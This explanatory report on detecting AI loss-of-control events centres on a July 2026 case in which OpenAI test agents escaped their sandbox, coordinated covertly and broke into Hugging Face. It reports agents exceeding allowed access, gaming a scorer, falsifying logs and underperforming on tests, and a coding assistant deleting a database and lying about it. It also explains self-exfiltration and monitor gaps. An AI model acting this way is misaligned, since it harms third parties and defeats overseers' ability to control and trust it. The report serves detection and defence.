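# Recognizing an AI loss-of-control event while it is happening

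## What counts as a loss-of-control event, and what it means to recognize one

An AI loss-of-control event occurs when an AI system acts outside its authorized limits and its operators cannot, at that moment, prevent or stop it. The most relevant systems here are AI agents, which combine a large language model with the means to run code, use other software and work through long tasks with little supervision. The operators may be the company that trained the model or a customer that runs it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one such event from July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems.

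Recognizing an event means knowing about it early enough to act. This is hard because an agent doing something forbidden mostly does the same things as one that isn't. Both log in, copy files and start programs many times a day, and people read only a small part of the record. Officers who watch for missile launches and doctors who watch for epidemics have faced a similar problem for longer, so much of the vocabulary comes from them.

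### Competing definitions

Researchers and governments have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. This matters for detection because the definition determines how bad things must get before the term applies.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorized constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. This definition focuses on what the operator can do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, puts more weight on the outcome. It describes human oversight failing to adequately constrain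 an autonomous, general-purpose AI, which leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

Other definitions add a condition about regaining control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for severe cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves it for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower threshold, which is humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025).

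Even a small incident can count as loss of control under one of these definitions and not another. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, made up more than 4,000 user records to cover the gap, and falsely told its user that no rollback was possible. The European wording, read literally, covers this incident because nobody was reliably directing the assistant, but the *International AI Safety Report* wording excludes it because people regained control easily.

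Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, drew this contrast and proposed grades instead of a single definition. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that at least one of four official definitions could cover, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then plotted each scenario by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The result was three grades:

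- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, and easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the $1 billion at which the US government, in a 2011 risk assessment, began to treat a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
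- Strict loss of control: permanent and total harm, such as human extinction. The other four fall here.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control. They worry that a loose definition will lead people to raise false alarms over minor failures until policymakers stop taking the subject seriously. That worry is reasonable, and the grades are useful for deciding which laws and emergency plans should apply to which events, but they are much less useful to someone watching an event unfold. For one thing, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the two scales are in practice one. More importantly, the damage can't be totaled until afterwards, and three hours into an escape nobody knows whether it will come to ten thousand dollars or ten billion.

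For detection, then, the operator's position at the time is the better test, so "loss-of-control event" will keep the meaning given in the opening sentence. This is close to IST's sense, except that the loss may be temporary and an operator who does not know what the system is doing counts as unable to stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and a failure at any point in the loop can be enough to lose it. An operator can therefore lose control while the off switch still works, because they do not know they need to press it.

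A drawback of this choice is that it includes small episodes, such as the deleted database. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers only catastrophic events and remarks in a footnote that detecting these may often be substantially easier. That is no doubt true, but detection may also come rather late.

The definition also leaves out a slower kind of loss, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they no longer meaningfully supervise those systems. Barrett and colleagues note that some researchers call this accumulative, as opposed to decisive, loss of control. It may be just as serious, but it has no clear beginning to detect. Gradual loss could also lead to sudden loss, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes with Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly". Most of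 what follows concerns sudden loss.

### Self-exfiltration and capability jumps

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Self-exfiltration occurs when an AI system copies its own weights to computers that its developer does not control. Switching off the original would then achieve little, because the copy could still be run.

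The developer is best placed to notice an AI system copying itself to an outside server, but only for a short time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list the traces that a system leaves when it tries to get outside resources: anomalous calls to other software, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, and attempts to move data out. Someone may also notice the transfer because the weights of a leading model are a very large set of files. Once the copy is running elsewhere, those traces stop. The cloud company then sees only a rented server doing heavy computation for a customer who passed an identity check, as it does with a great many other customers.

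In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of this kind, including the identity checks, but it cited a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights. The report's judgment predates the July intrusion, so it would be unwise to rely on it now.

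A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is faster than the earlier trend predicted. An observer would see it in test results. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the best agent could complete one-hour tasks in January, the trend would predict two-hour tasks in August. An agent that could complete eight-hour tasks in August would be 14 months ahead of the trend, because three doublings would normally take 21 months.

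A jump in capability is not yet a loss-of-control event, because no system has crossed any limit. It matters because the limits were set for a weaker model. A closed test environment that held the January agent may not hold the August one. Apollo Research describes a more specific route to loss of control, in which companies could speed up progress by using AI to automate their own AI research, then lose control of the stronger systems that result, especially if a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) passes the fault on to its successors. When Anthropic released a model with unusually strong hacking skills in April 2026, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argued that policymakers should view it as a loss-of-control matter, not only a misuse one.

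Test results can also understate a jump in capability. The *International AI Safety Report* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Flat scores may therefore mean that a model's capabilities have not improved or that the model is underperforming.

### Three questions for a watcher

Whoever is on watch must answer three questions, usually in this order: Is something happening? What is it? How large is it, and how fast is it growing? Research has covered these questions unevenly. Gruetzemacher sets out a sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery, but leaves the first two out of scope. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

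To tell whether an event is under way, a watcher needs to have decided beforehand what to look for. An indicator is a kind of observation, chosen in advance, that would suggest the event is happening. An indication is an actual observation that matches it. Parents who tell a babysitter to call if the child's temperature passes 39°C have chosen an indicator, and a reading of 39.4°C at nine o'clock is an indication. The distinction comes from military intelligence, where the signs concern an enemy's intentions and capabilities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted it to the behaviour of AI systems.

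Indications can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert when no dangerous event is under way, such as a smoke detector going off over burnt toast. A miss is a dangerous event that raises no alert, or whose alert someone explains away, as when a driver hears the brakes grinding and blames the road surface.

How much to believe an alert depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases watched. Most people ignore car alarms, and they are mostly right to, because thefts are rare and passing lorries are common. The arithmetic is harsher than intuition suggests. Let b be the base rate, h the share of real events that a monitor flags, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Then the share of alerts that are real is

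h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents carry out a million runs in a month and ten of them are real loss-of-control events. A monitor flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. That makes nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,100 is real. The monitor is quite accurate by ordinary standards, but the staff who check its alerts would still spend nearly all their time on false ones. They therefore need triage, a quick first judgment of which alerts deserve attention and how urgently, like the one an emergency department nurse makes about arriving patients. A further difficulty with AI loss of control is that nobody has a long enough record to say what share of runs are real events.

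Responders who notice that something is wrong still need to find out what caused it, because the right response depends on the cause. An unexpected connection to an outside server might come from an escaped agent, a human intruder with a stolen password, or a careless engineer. Gruetzemacher separates accidental events, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against attempts to stop it. Disconnecting the agents from each other may end an accident, but an adversarial system may adapt or leave dormant copies behind.

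This is also where many misses seem likely to occur. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two cases that better sensors would not fix. In one, a supervisor observes the system's behaviour accurately but does not think of the harm in question as a threat. In the other, a supervisor has seen the system perform well for so long that checking its output now seems pointless.

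Estimating the current size of an event from late and incomplete reports is called nowcasting. The method divides the number of reports so far by the fraction that normally arrives by this stage. If investigators have found 12 compromised machines by the second day, and in past intrusions they had found a third by then, the best guess is that 36 are compromised. The fraction is the weak point, because it has to come from earlier events of the same kind, and there have been almost no AI escapes. Growth is even harder to estimate, because a count that rises from three machines to 12 overnight may mean that the event quadrupled or that more people started looking.

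### The race against irreversibility

Detection delay is the time from the start of an event until someone responsible recognizes it. If a pipe under the bath starts to leak on Monday, a stain appears on the ceiling below on Thursday and the owner works out the cause on Saturday, the delay is five days, including the two days when the stain was visible.

Recognition only starts the next stage, since somebody must then decide what to do, and somebody must carry it out. People keep control of the outcome only if

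detection delay + decision time + containment time < time until the event becomes irreversible

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one copy of an AI escapes, the number of copies doubles every six hours, and responders can shut down at most 1,000 machines. After ten doublings, or 60 hours, there are 1,024 copies, too many to contain. If the decision to act takes 24 hours and containment takes another 12, responders have 24 hours to detect the escape. If the copies double every three hours instead, the limit falls to 30 hours. At that speed or faster, better detection alone doesn't help, because the decision and containment still take 36 hours and even immediate detection would be too late.

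There is no single deadline for regaining control. Gruetzemacher distinguishes events in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and an event could plausibly pass from the first kind to the second. Early on, operators might respond by cutting off one data centre. Later, their remaining options might include shutting down networks or power supplies, which would itself do enormous harm. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

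Some events may also happen too fast for any human decision, as Gruetzemacher and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out. For accidental events, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. These reduce decision time to almost nothing because people make the decision in advance. Gruetzemacher adds that response should still work when detection and verification work poorly. That seems optimistic, at least for circuit-breakers, because a measurement triggers the cut-off, so it depends on detection too. Every false alarm would shut something down.

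### Long-range warning and event warning

Long-range warnings and event warnings call for different actions, as do a sign that reads "extreme fire danger" and a column of smoke. A long-range warning shows over months or years that a danger is growing, and is needed by the people who set budgets, write rules and build safeguards. An event warning shows that an event has begun, so it has to reach someone with the authority to disconnect a system immediately.

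Somani and colleagues note that detection now relies on tests of models before release and on monitoring by developers afterwards. The tests give long-range warning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking what it calls precursor capabilities, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, and the same sort of test would reveal a capability jump. Only monitoring of live systems can show that a particular agent is copying itself out at this moment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the word "indication" for both laboratory findings and incidents in the field, which makes the two easy to confuse. A model that resists shutdown in an experiment is evidence that the danger has grown, but very little evidence that a loss-of-control event is happening now.

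Long-range warning can still help the person on watch correct their estimate of the base rate. Suppose that, in the example of the million runs, a new generation of models raises the number of real events from 10 to 100. With the same monitor and the same rate of mistakes, about one alert in 110 is now real, up from one in 1,100. Any single alert is still probably false, but a team that treated alerts as it did last year would underestimate the chance that one is real by a factor of ten.

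## July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. The agents had been leaving traces on OpenAI's systems since April. Staff noticed some of these in May, June and early July, and each time the testing either continued or resumed within days. On July 20, a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

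The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, which gives its times in UTC.

### The test

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI agent can hack. Each task names a flaw in a piece of software, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test with many of its usual safeguards off to find out the most its models could do. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible.

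An experimental research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent was responsible for most of the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network and that did have internet access. Many of them shared credentials for the store, so they could see files that other agents left there.

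### April to June: a file, a message board and a port sweep

The first known trace is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on April 20 at 07:59. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed it at the time. It would have been a weak sign, because agents write files all day. But Artifactory was meant for agents to download from, so a monitor that flagged every agent upload might have raised fairly few false alarms.

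On May 8, during a training run, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent was missing a file it needed and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were now exchanging messages through the store, and on May 26 agents used it to get onto the internet.

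Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. These were strong indications of a loss of control. Agents were online against the rules and nobody was preventing it, which is already a small loss-of-control event. OpenAI has not said which team saw this, how the team interpreted it, or whether it tried to intervene. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

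On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The next alert came on June 27, a month after the previous one, when a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many of the numbered entry points on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

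Detection worked well here. The alert came less than 28 hours after the agents gained administrator rights, and the diagnosis was largely right, though the responders do not seem to have found the new accounts. But OpenAI misjudged what the activity meant. It has not published its reasoning, which was probably that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an agent scanning a network during the test appears to be doing its job. This resembles the supervisor described earlier, who observes a system accurately but does not see its behavior as a threat. A better indicator for a hacking test would have been any activity aimed at something other than the assigned target. A port sweep of OpenAI's research network would have met that criterion, and so would the message board.

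### The outage and the restart

The run continued, and late on July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50. This time they found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized plug-ins that could run commands, and other signs that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on July 6. The same day they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

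The responders treated this as a software vulnerability, and their work was a quick and sensible response to one. But the flaw was only the agents' means of getting out. They were still trying to get out and still had tasks they could not solve, and some had come through training in which getting out had worked. Rebuilding the store also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, since the leaders in charge did not know what the board was.

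The log records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store at 12:56 on July 6, less than 12 hours after the rebuild. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed this further sign. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

On July 8 at 00:06, agents reached the internet again by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. By that afternoon, they also had a new message board.

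OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The failure to act seems to have been the larger problem. One person at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and another had seen it in June, but neither observation reached anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests.

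### The break-in, as Hugging Face saw it

Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems using login credentials that were already exposed online and flaws in the site's software. They first extracted internal data at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11. They ran their first command on one of the company's servers at 16:07, and in less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

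Hugging Face detected the attack largely with AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company uses a language model to sort through records from its security tools and separate real signals from daily noise. The company found the attack by connecting several signals, none of which was enough to reveal it alone.

Combining weak signals makes an intrusion easier to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of an intrusion on a given day are 1 to 10,000, and that a certain unusual event is five times as likely during an intrusion as on a quiet day. One such event raises the odds to 5 to 10,000, which is too low to justify an alert, so a system that judges each event separately would never raise one. Six events, if they are independent, raise the odds to 15,625 to 10,000, or a probability of about 61%. Real signals are seldom independent,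 since one badly configured program can set off several at once, so the true probability would be lower.

This seems close to what happened early on. According to SANS, a security training company, the agents' scouting showed up as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for referral to a person.

Combining the signals still did not bring a person in quickly. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on July 27, and commentators differ slightly on what it shows. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security produced signals, but the alerts were not made urgent enough, so the signals were not connected while the attack was running. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the AI system did connect the signals but then failed to alert the on-call team. In both accounts, the information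 existed before anyone acted on it.

Among its repairs, Hugging Face promised that a high-severity signal would now page a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which also suggests that an urgent signal could wait over a weekend before July. The agents spent most of their time inside on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has not said when a person first recognized the attack. On Thursday, July 16, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after its security team had cut off network access. If staff recognized the attack on Monday, they did so between 43 and 58 hours after the first loss of data.

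Faster paging would shorten that only if the system labels the signal as high-severity in the first place. If the label was the weak point, as noze's account suggests, the new pager will stay silent in the same situation. (Hugging Face says it has improved its detection as well, without giving details.)

SANS recommends also using decoys as indicators, such as fake credentials that no honest user has reason to touch. These could help a great deal with the base-rate problem. In the earlier example of a million runs, the monitor produced about 10,000 false alerts and nine true ones. A decoy that caught the same nine events and wrongly flagged one harmless run in a million would produce about one false alert. Decoys work only if the intruder touches them, but these agents were searching for exposed credentials. On July 10 at 09:41, an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials to the message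 board. If one had been a decoy, Hugging Face might have received an alert about 19 hours before it lost any data.

Hugging Face was partly right about who the intruder was. On July 16, it said that an "autonomous agent framework", apparently built on security research software, had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model was involved, but it considered both a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards and an openly downloadable model without any. In either case, a person would have wanted the attack to happen. The disclosure did not mention the possibility that an AI company had lost track of its own test. Hugging Face also reported the incident to law enforcement.

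Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. Any team that expects to investigate an AI event as fast as it unfolds would do well to have a model ready beforehand that will analyse such records.

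### July 19 and 20: two investigations become one

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

At 12:03 on Sunday, July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials, and responders later connected this to ExploitGym. At 17:37 they began to stop the runs. A separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own network had set off the alert. That attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI discovered the break-in partly by luck. If the agents had left its internal systems alone after July 13, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the event only from Hugging Face.

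OpenAI's responders found a set of Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had stolen them, and that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the exchange from a talk OpenAI gave in August and notes that this was how OpenAI learned the two incidents were the same.

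A match like this is much stronger evidence than similar methods, which many unrelated intruders share. Two unrelated intruders are very unlikely to hold the same secret credentials and use the same storage account. Checking for a match takes only a short list from each company, and the companies could in principle have compared lists on July 17, when they were already in contact. OpenAI knew by then that an autonomous agent had attacked Hugging Face with what looked like security research software, and that OpenAI itself was running thousands of autonomous agents on a security test. The connection was harder to see at the time than it looks in hindsight, but a rule that AI companies check their own test logs whenever someone reports an attack by an unknown AI agent would take very little effort to follow.

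Between July 13 and July 20, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that the intruder was a Chinese company's model. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction at length, asks readers to imagine that scenario, which he thinks would have been an international crisis (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI was also slow to work out what kind of event this was. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updated into September, OpenAI says it first understood the incident mainly as a security matter and only later saw the cause as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The initial view affected its response. On July 5 a security team fixed a hole, and tests resumed two days later.

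### How long each step took

The published timestamps are good enough to compute most of the delays.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First file from an agent (April 20, 07:59) | OpenAI's last alert (July 19, 12:03) | 90 days |
| First internet access through Artifactory (May 26, 18:24) | First loss of Hugging Face data (July 11, 04:38) | 45 days |
| Port-sweep alert (June 27, hour unpublished) | First loss of Hugging Face data | 13 to 14 days |
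| Renewed internet access (July 8, 00:06) | First loss of Hugging Face data | 3 days 5 hours |
| Renewed internet access | OpenAI's last alert | 11 days 12 hours |
| First loss of Hugging Face data | OpenAI's last alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's last alert | First runs stopped (July 19, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

After the restart on July 7, detection was far too slow. The first harm to another company came about 77 hours after internet access resumed, but responders didn't get an alert until 276 hours after. Even an immediate decision on July 19 would have come more than a week too late for Hugging Face.

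Before the restart, the delay was in deciding to stop the tests. The June 27 alert left nearly two weeks to do so, and responders already knew which test was involved. A single detection delay for the whole event would therefore be misleading, because the figure ranges from about a day to three months, depending on what counts as the start and whose knowledge counts as recognition.

Containment took ten days from the alert, longer than the last row suggests. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving this family of models, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. It took this long even though no model had copied itself elsewhere and the operator owned all the computers the models ran on.

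All three of OpenAI's security alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, fell on a weekend. With only three cases, this may be chance. OpenAI does not say whether thinner staffing affected any decision, but it's worth checking because agents keep running on weekends.

### From one intruder to 700 agents

The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13. Public knowledge of its size went on growing for another two months.

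Hugging Face's first notice described the intruder as a single framework. On July 27 the company published a much fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026), which covers four and a half days of activity. OpenAI (2026) had already named its own models as the source on July 21, and it later added other services to the list of those affected. The largest revision came on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In September, *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reported on earlier activity that an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found.

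| Published | By | Size as then known |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | One "autonomous agent framework", more than 17,000 recorded events |
| July 21 | OpenAI | At least two OpenAI models, one company attacked |
| July 27 | Hugging Face | 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters |
| July 28 | OpenAI | Four accounts on four other services as well |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Commands run on 41 Hugging Face servers, four private code repositories copied |
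| August 26 | Wijk and colleagues | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of them in the attack |
| September 17 | Cross | Two Hugging Face accounts compromised and part of the network mapped in May |

The count of actions hardly changed, but the count of agents rose from one to 700. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did, but the agents worked through shared outside servers, so hundreds of them could look like one. The message board that connected them was inside OpenAI's network, and only OpenAI could have counted its users. Anyone who estimates the size of an AI event from a victim's reports should therefore distinguish the number of agents from the number of actions or damaged machines. On the first day, the number of actions or damaged machines may be fairly accurate, but the number of agents may be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

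Even the count of actions is a minimum, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, mostly from logs that the agents had left on an outside server. Noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Responders could also have overcounted. SANS describes them sorting through events cluttered with agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malicious software.

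A lack of evidence needs the same caution. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, which seemed to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data was taken. The September report also showed why caution is needed. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential on May 13, but not the wider probing that Wiedermann-Moeller found. Neither he nor OpenAI has found direct evidence linking that probing to the July attack.

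Estimating growth during the attack would have been just as hard. According to noze, the recovered actions numbered 3,779 on July 9, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 over the next four days. Someone who saw only the first two days would have seen a 70% fall and concluded that the activity was dying down, but it rose almost sevenfold the next day. July 10 was quiet because the agents were looking for a way in, and the rest of the attack went quickly once they had found one.

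The number of participants also jumped. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on July 8. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was escalating, over 90% quickly joined in. Participation later declined, only partly because of Hugging Face's actions. Many agents' runs ended early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off network access a day later.

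OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in this period, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. That is a very high base rate for a loss-of-control event, but it comes from one week of one test with safeguards off, so it is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

Some agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was wrong, and some declined to take part. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer website that uses METR's data, three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried. Agents that report other agents would be very useful for detecting such events, but as far as the published accounts show, these agents had no obvious way to report others.

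### What the outside investigators could check

The METR and Redwood investigation is the main independent check on OpenAI's account, but it has limits that matter for detection. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth perhaps $400,000.

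OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read date from July 7 or later. This leaves out the message board's beginnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network that led to the July 19 alert. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' report, though the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

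The data were incomplete because some of the agents' communication took place elsewhere. There was also too much data to read, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting choices. I would therefore trust the rough counts of agents, but not any exact figures.

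The most important gap is that OpenAI's response was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues did not examine who knew what on May 26, why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, or why tests resumed on July 7. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. What is known about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

Hugging Face and OpenAI at first thought the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it on tasks they believed to be impossible. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may be right, but intentions are hard to infer from server logs during an attack, and a responder would be unwise to wait until they are clear before cutting the connection.

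### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's monitors now page security and research staff around the clock about the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually on fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

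Under the new rule, a test stops unless someone can justify letting it run. Before July, the burden apparently fell on whoever wanted to stop it. The new default is sensible because an unnecessary pause loses some hours of research, while wrongly letting a test run may damage another company's infrastructure. Cross says Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its own.

If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert and the page had gone out immediately, the deadline would have passed at 12:33, about five hours before responders began to stop the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, took full control of an underlying machine, and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved one of the challenges the test had set.

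To follow the rule in practice, responders have to know what to pause. The July 19 alert concerned some credentials, and its connection to ExploitGym emerged only later. OpenAI says it is building tools to halt all tests of a given type or all agents of a given kind. Without these tools, the safe way to follow the rule would be to pause everything that might be responsible, which staff may be reluctant to do on a Sunday.

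It is less clear that the rule would have helped on June 27, when responders attributed the port sweep to a hacking test. If a "false positive" is an alert raised when nothing forbidden was happening, this alert wasn't one, and the run should have stopped. But if the term also covers activity with a known and apparently harmless cause, tired staff could have closed the alert in ten minutes and still complied with the rule. OpenAI says it is writing a list of behaviours that must be escalated, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, and this list will probably matter more than the rule's time limit.

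False alarms will also test the rule. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the monitors send 20 severe pages a week and staff can clear only 15 in time. Research then stops five times a week, nearly always because of a false alarm, and everyone involved has a reason to call the next alert false a little sooner. OpenAI has not published how many pages its monitors send.

### Would the new monitors have caught it?

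OpenAI says that if its current system had been running at the time, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts.

The timing is plausible. A page more than a day ahead would have to go out before 04:38 on July 10, and by then agents had been getting onto the internet for over two days. The monitor would not need to be very good. If it had a 10% chance of flagging each of the first 50 agents on the message board, and these chances were independent, the probability of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. The chances would not be fully independent, because copies of one model tend to reason alike, and a monitor that misses one may well miss most of them. Still, many of these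 agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing.

Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, so a monitor that read those would have had an honest record of their reasoning.

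Much of the claim also rests on coverage, which does not depend on hindsight because any reasonable monitor would have done better than none. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was already running chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It now requires them for all training by trial and error and all tests in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools.

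OpenAI's test of its monitors is weaker evidence because it used an event the company had already studied. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor for its reviews of past runs better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. It does not say how far those improvements are part of the system it would have used to page the security team. If they are, the test may overstate how well that system would detect a new event. The next event may involve agents that communicate differently or write down less of their reasoning.

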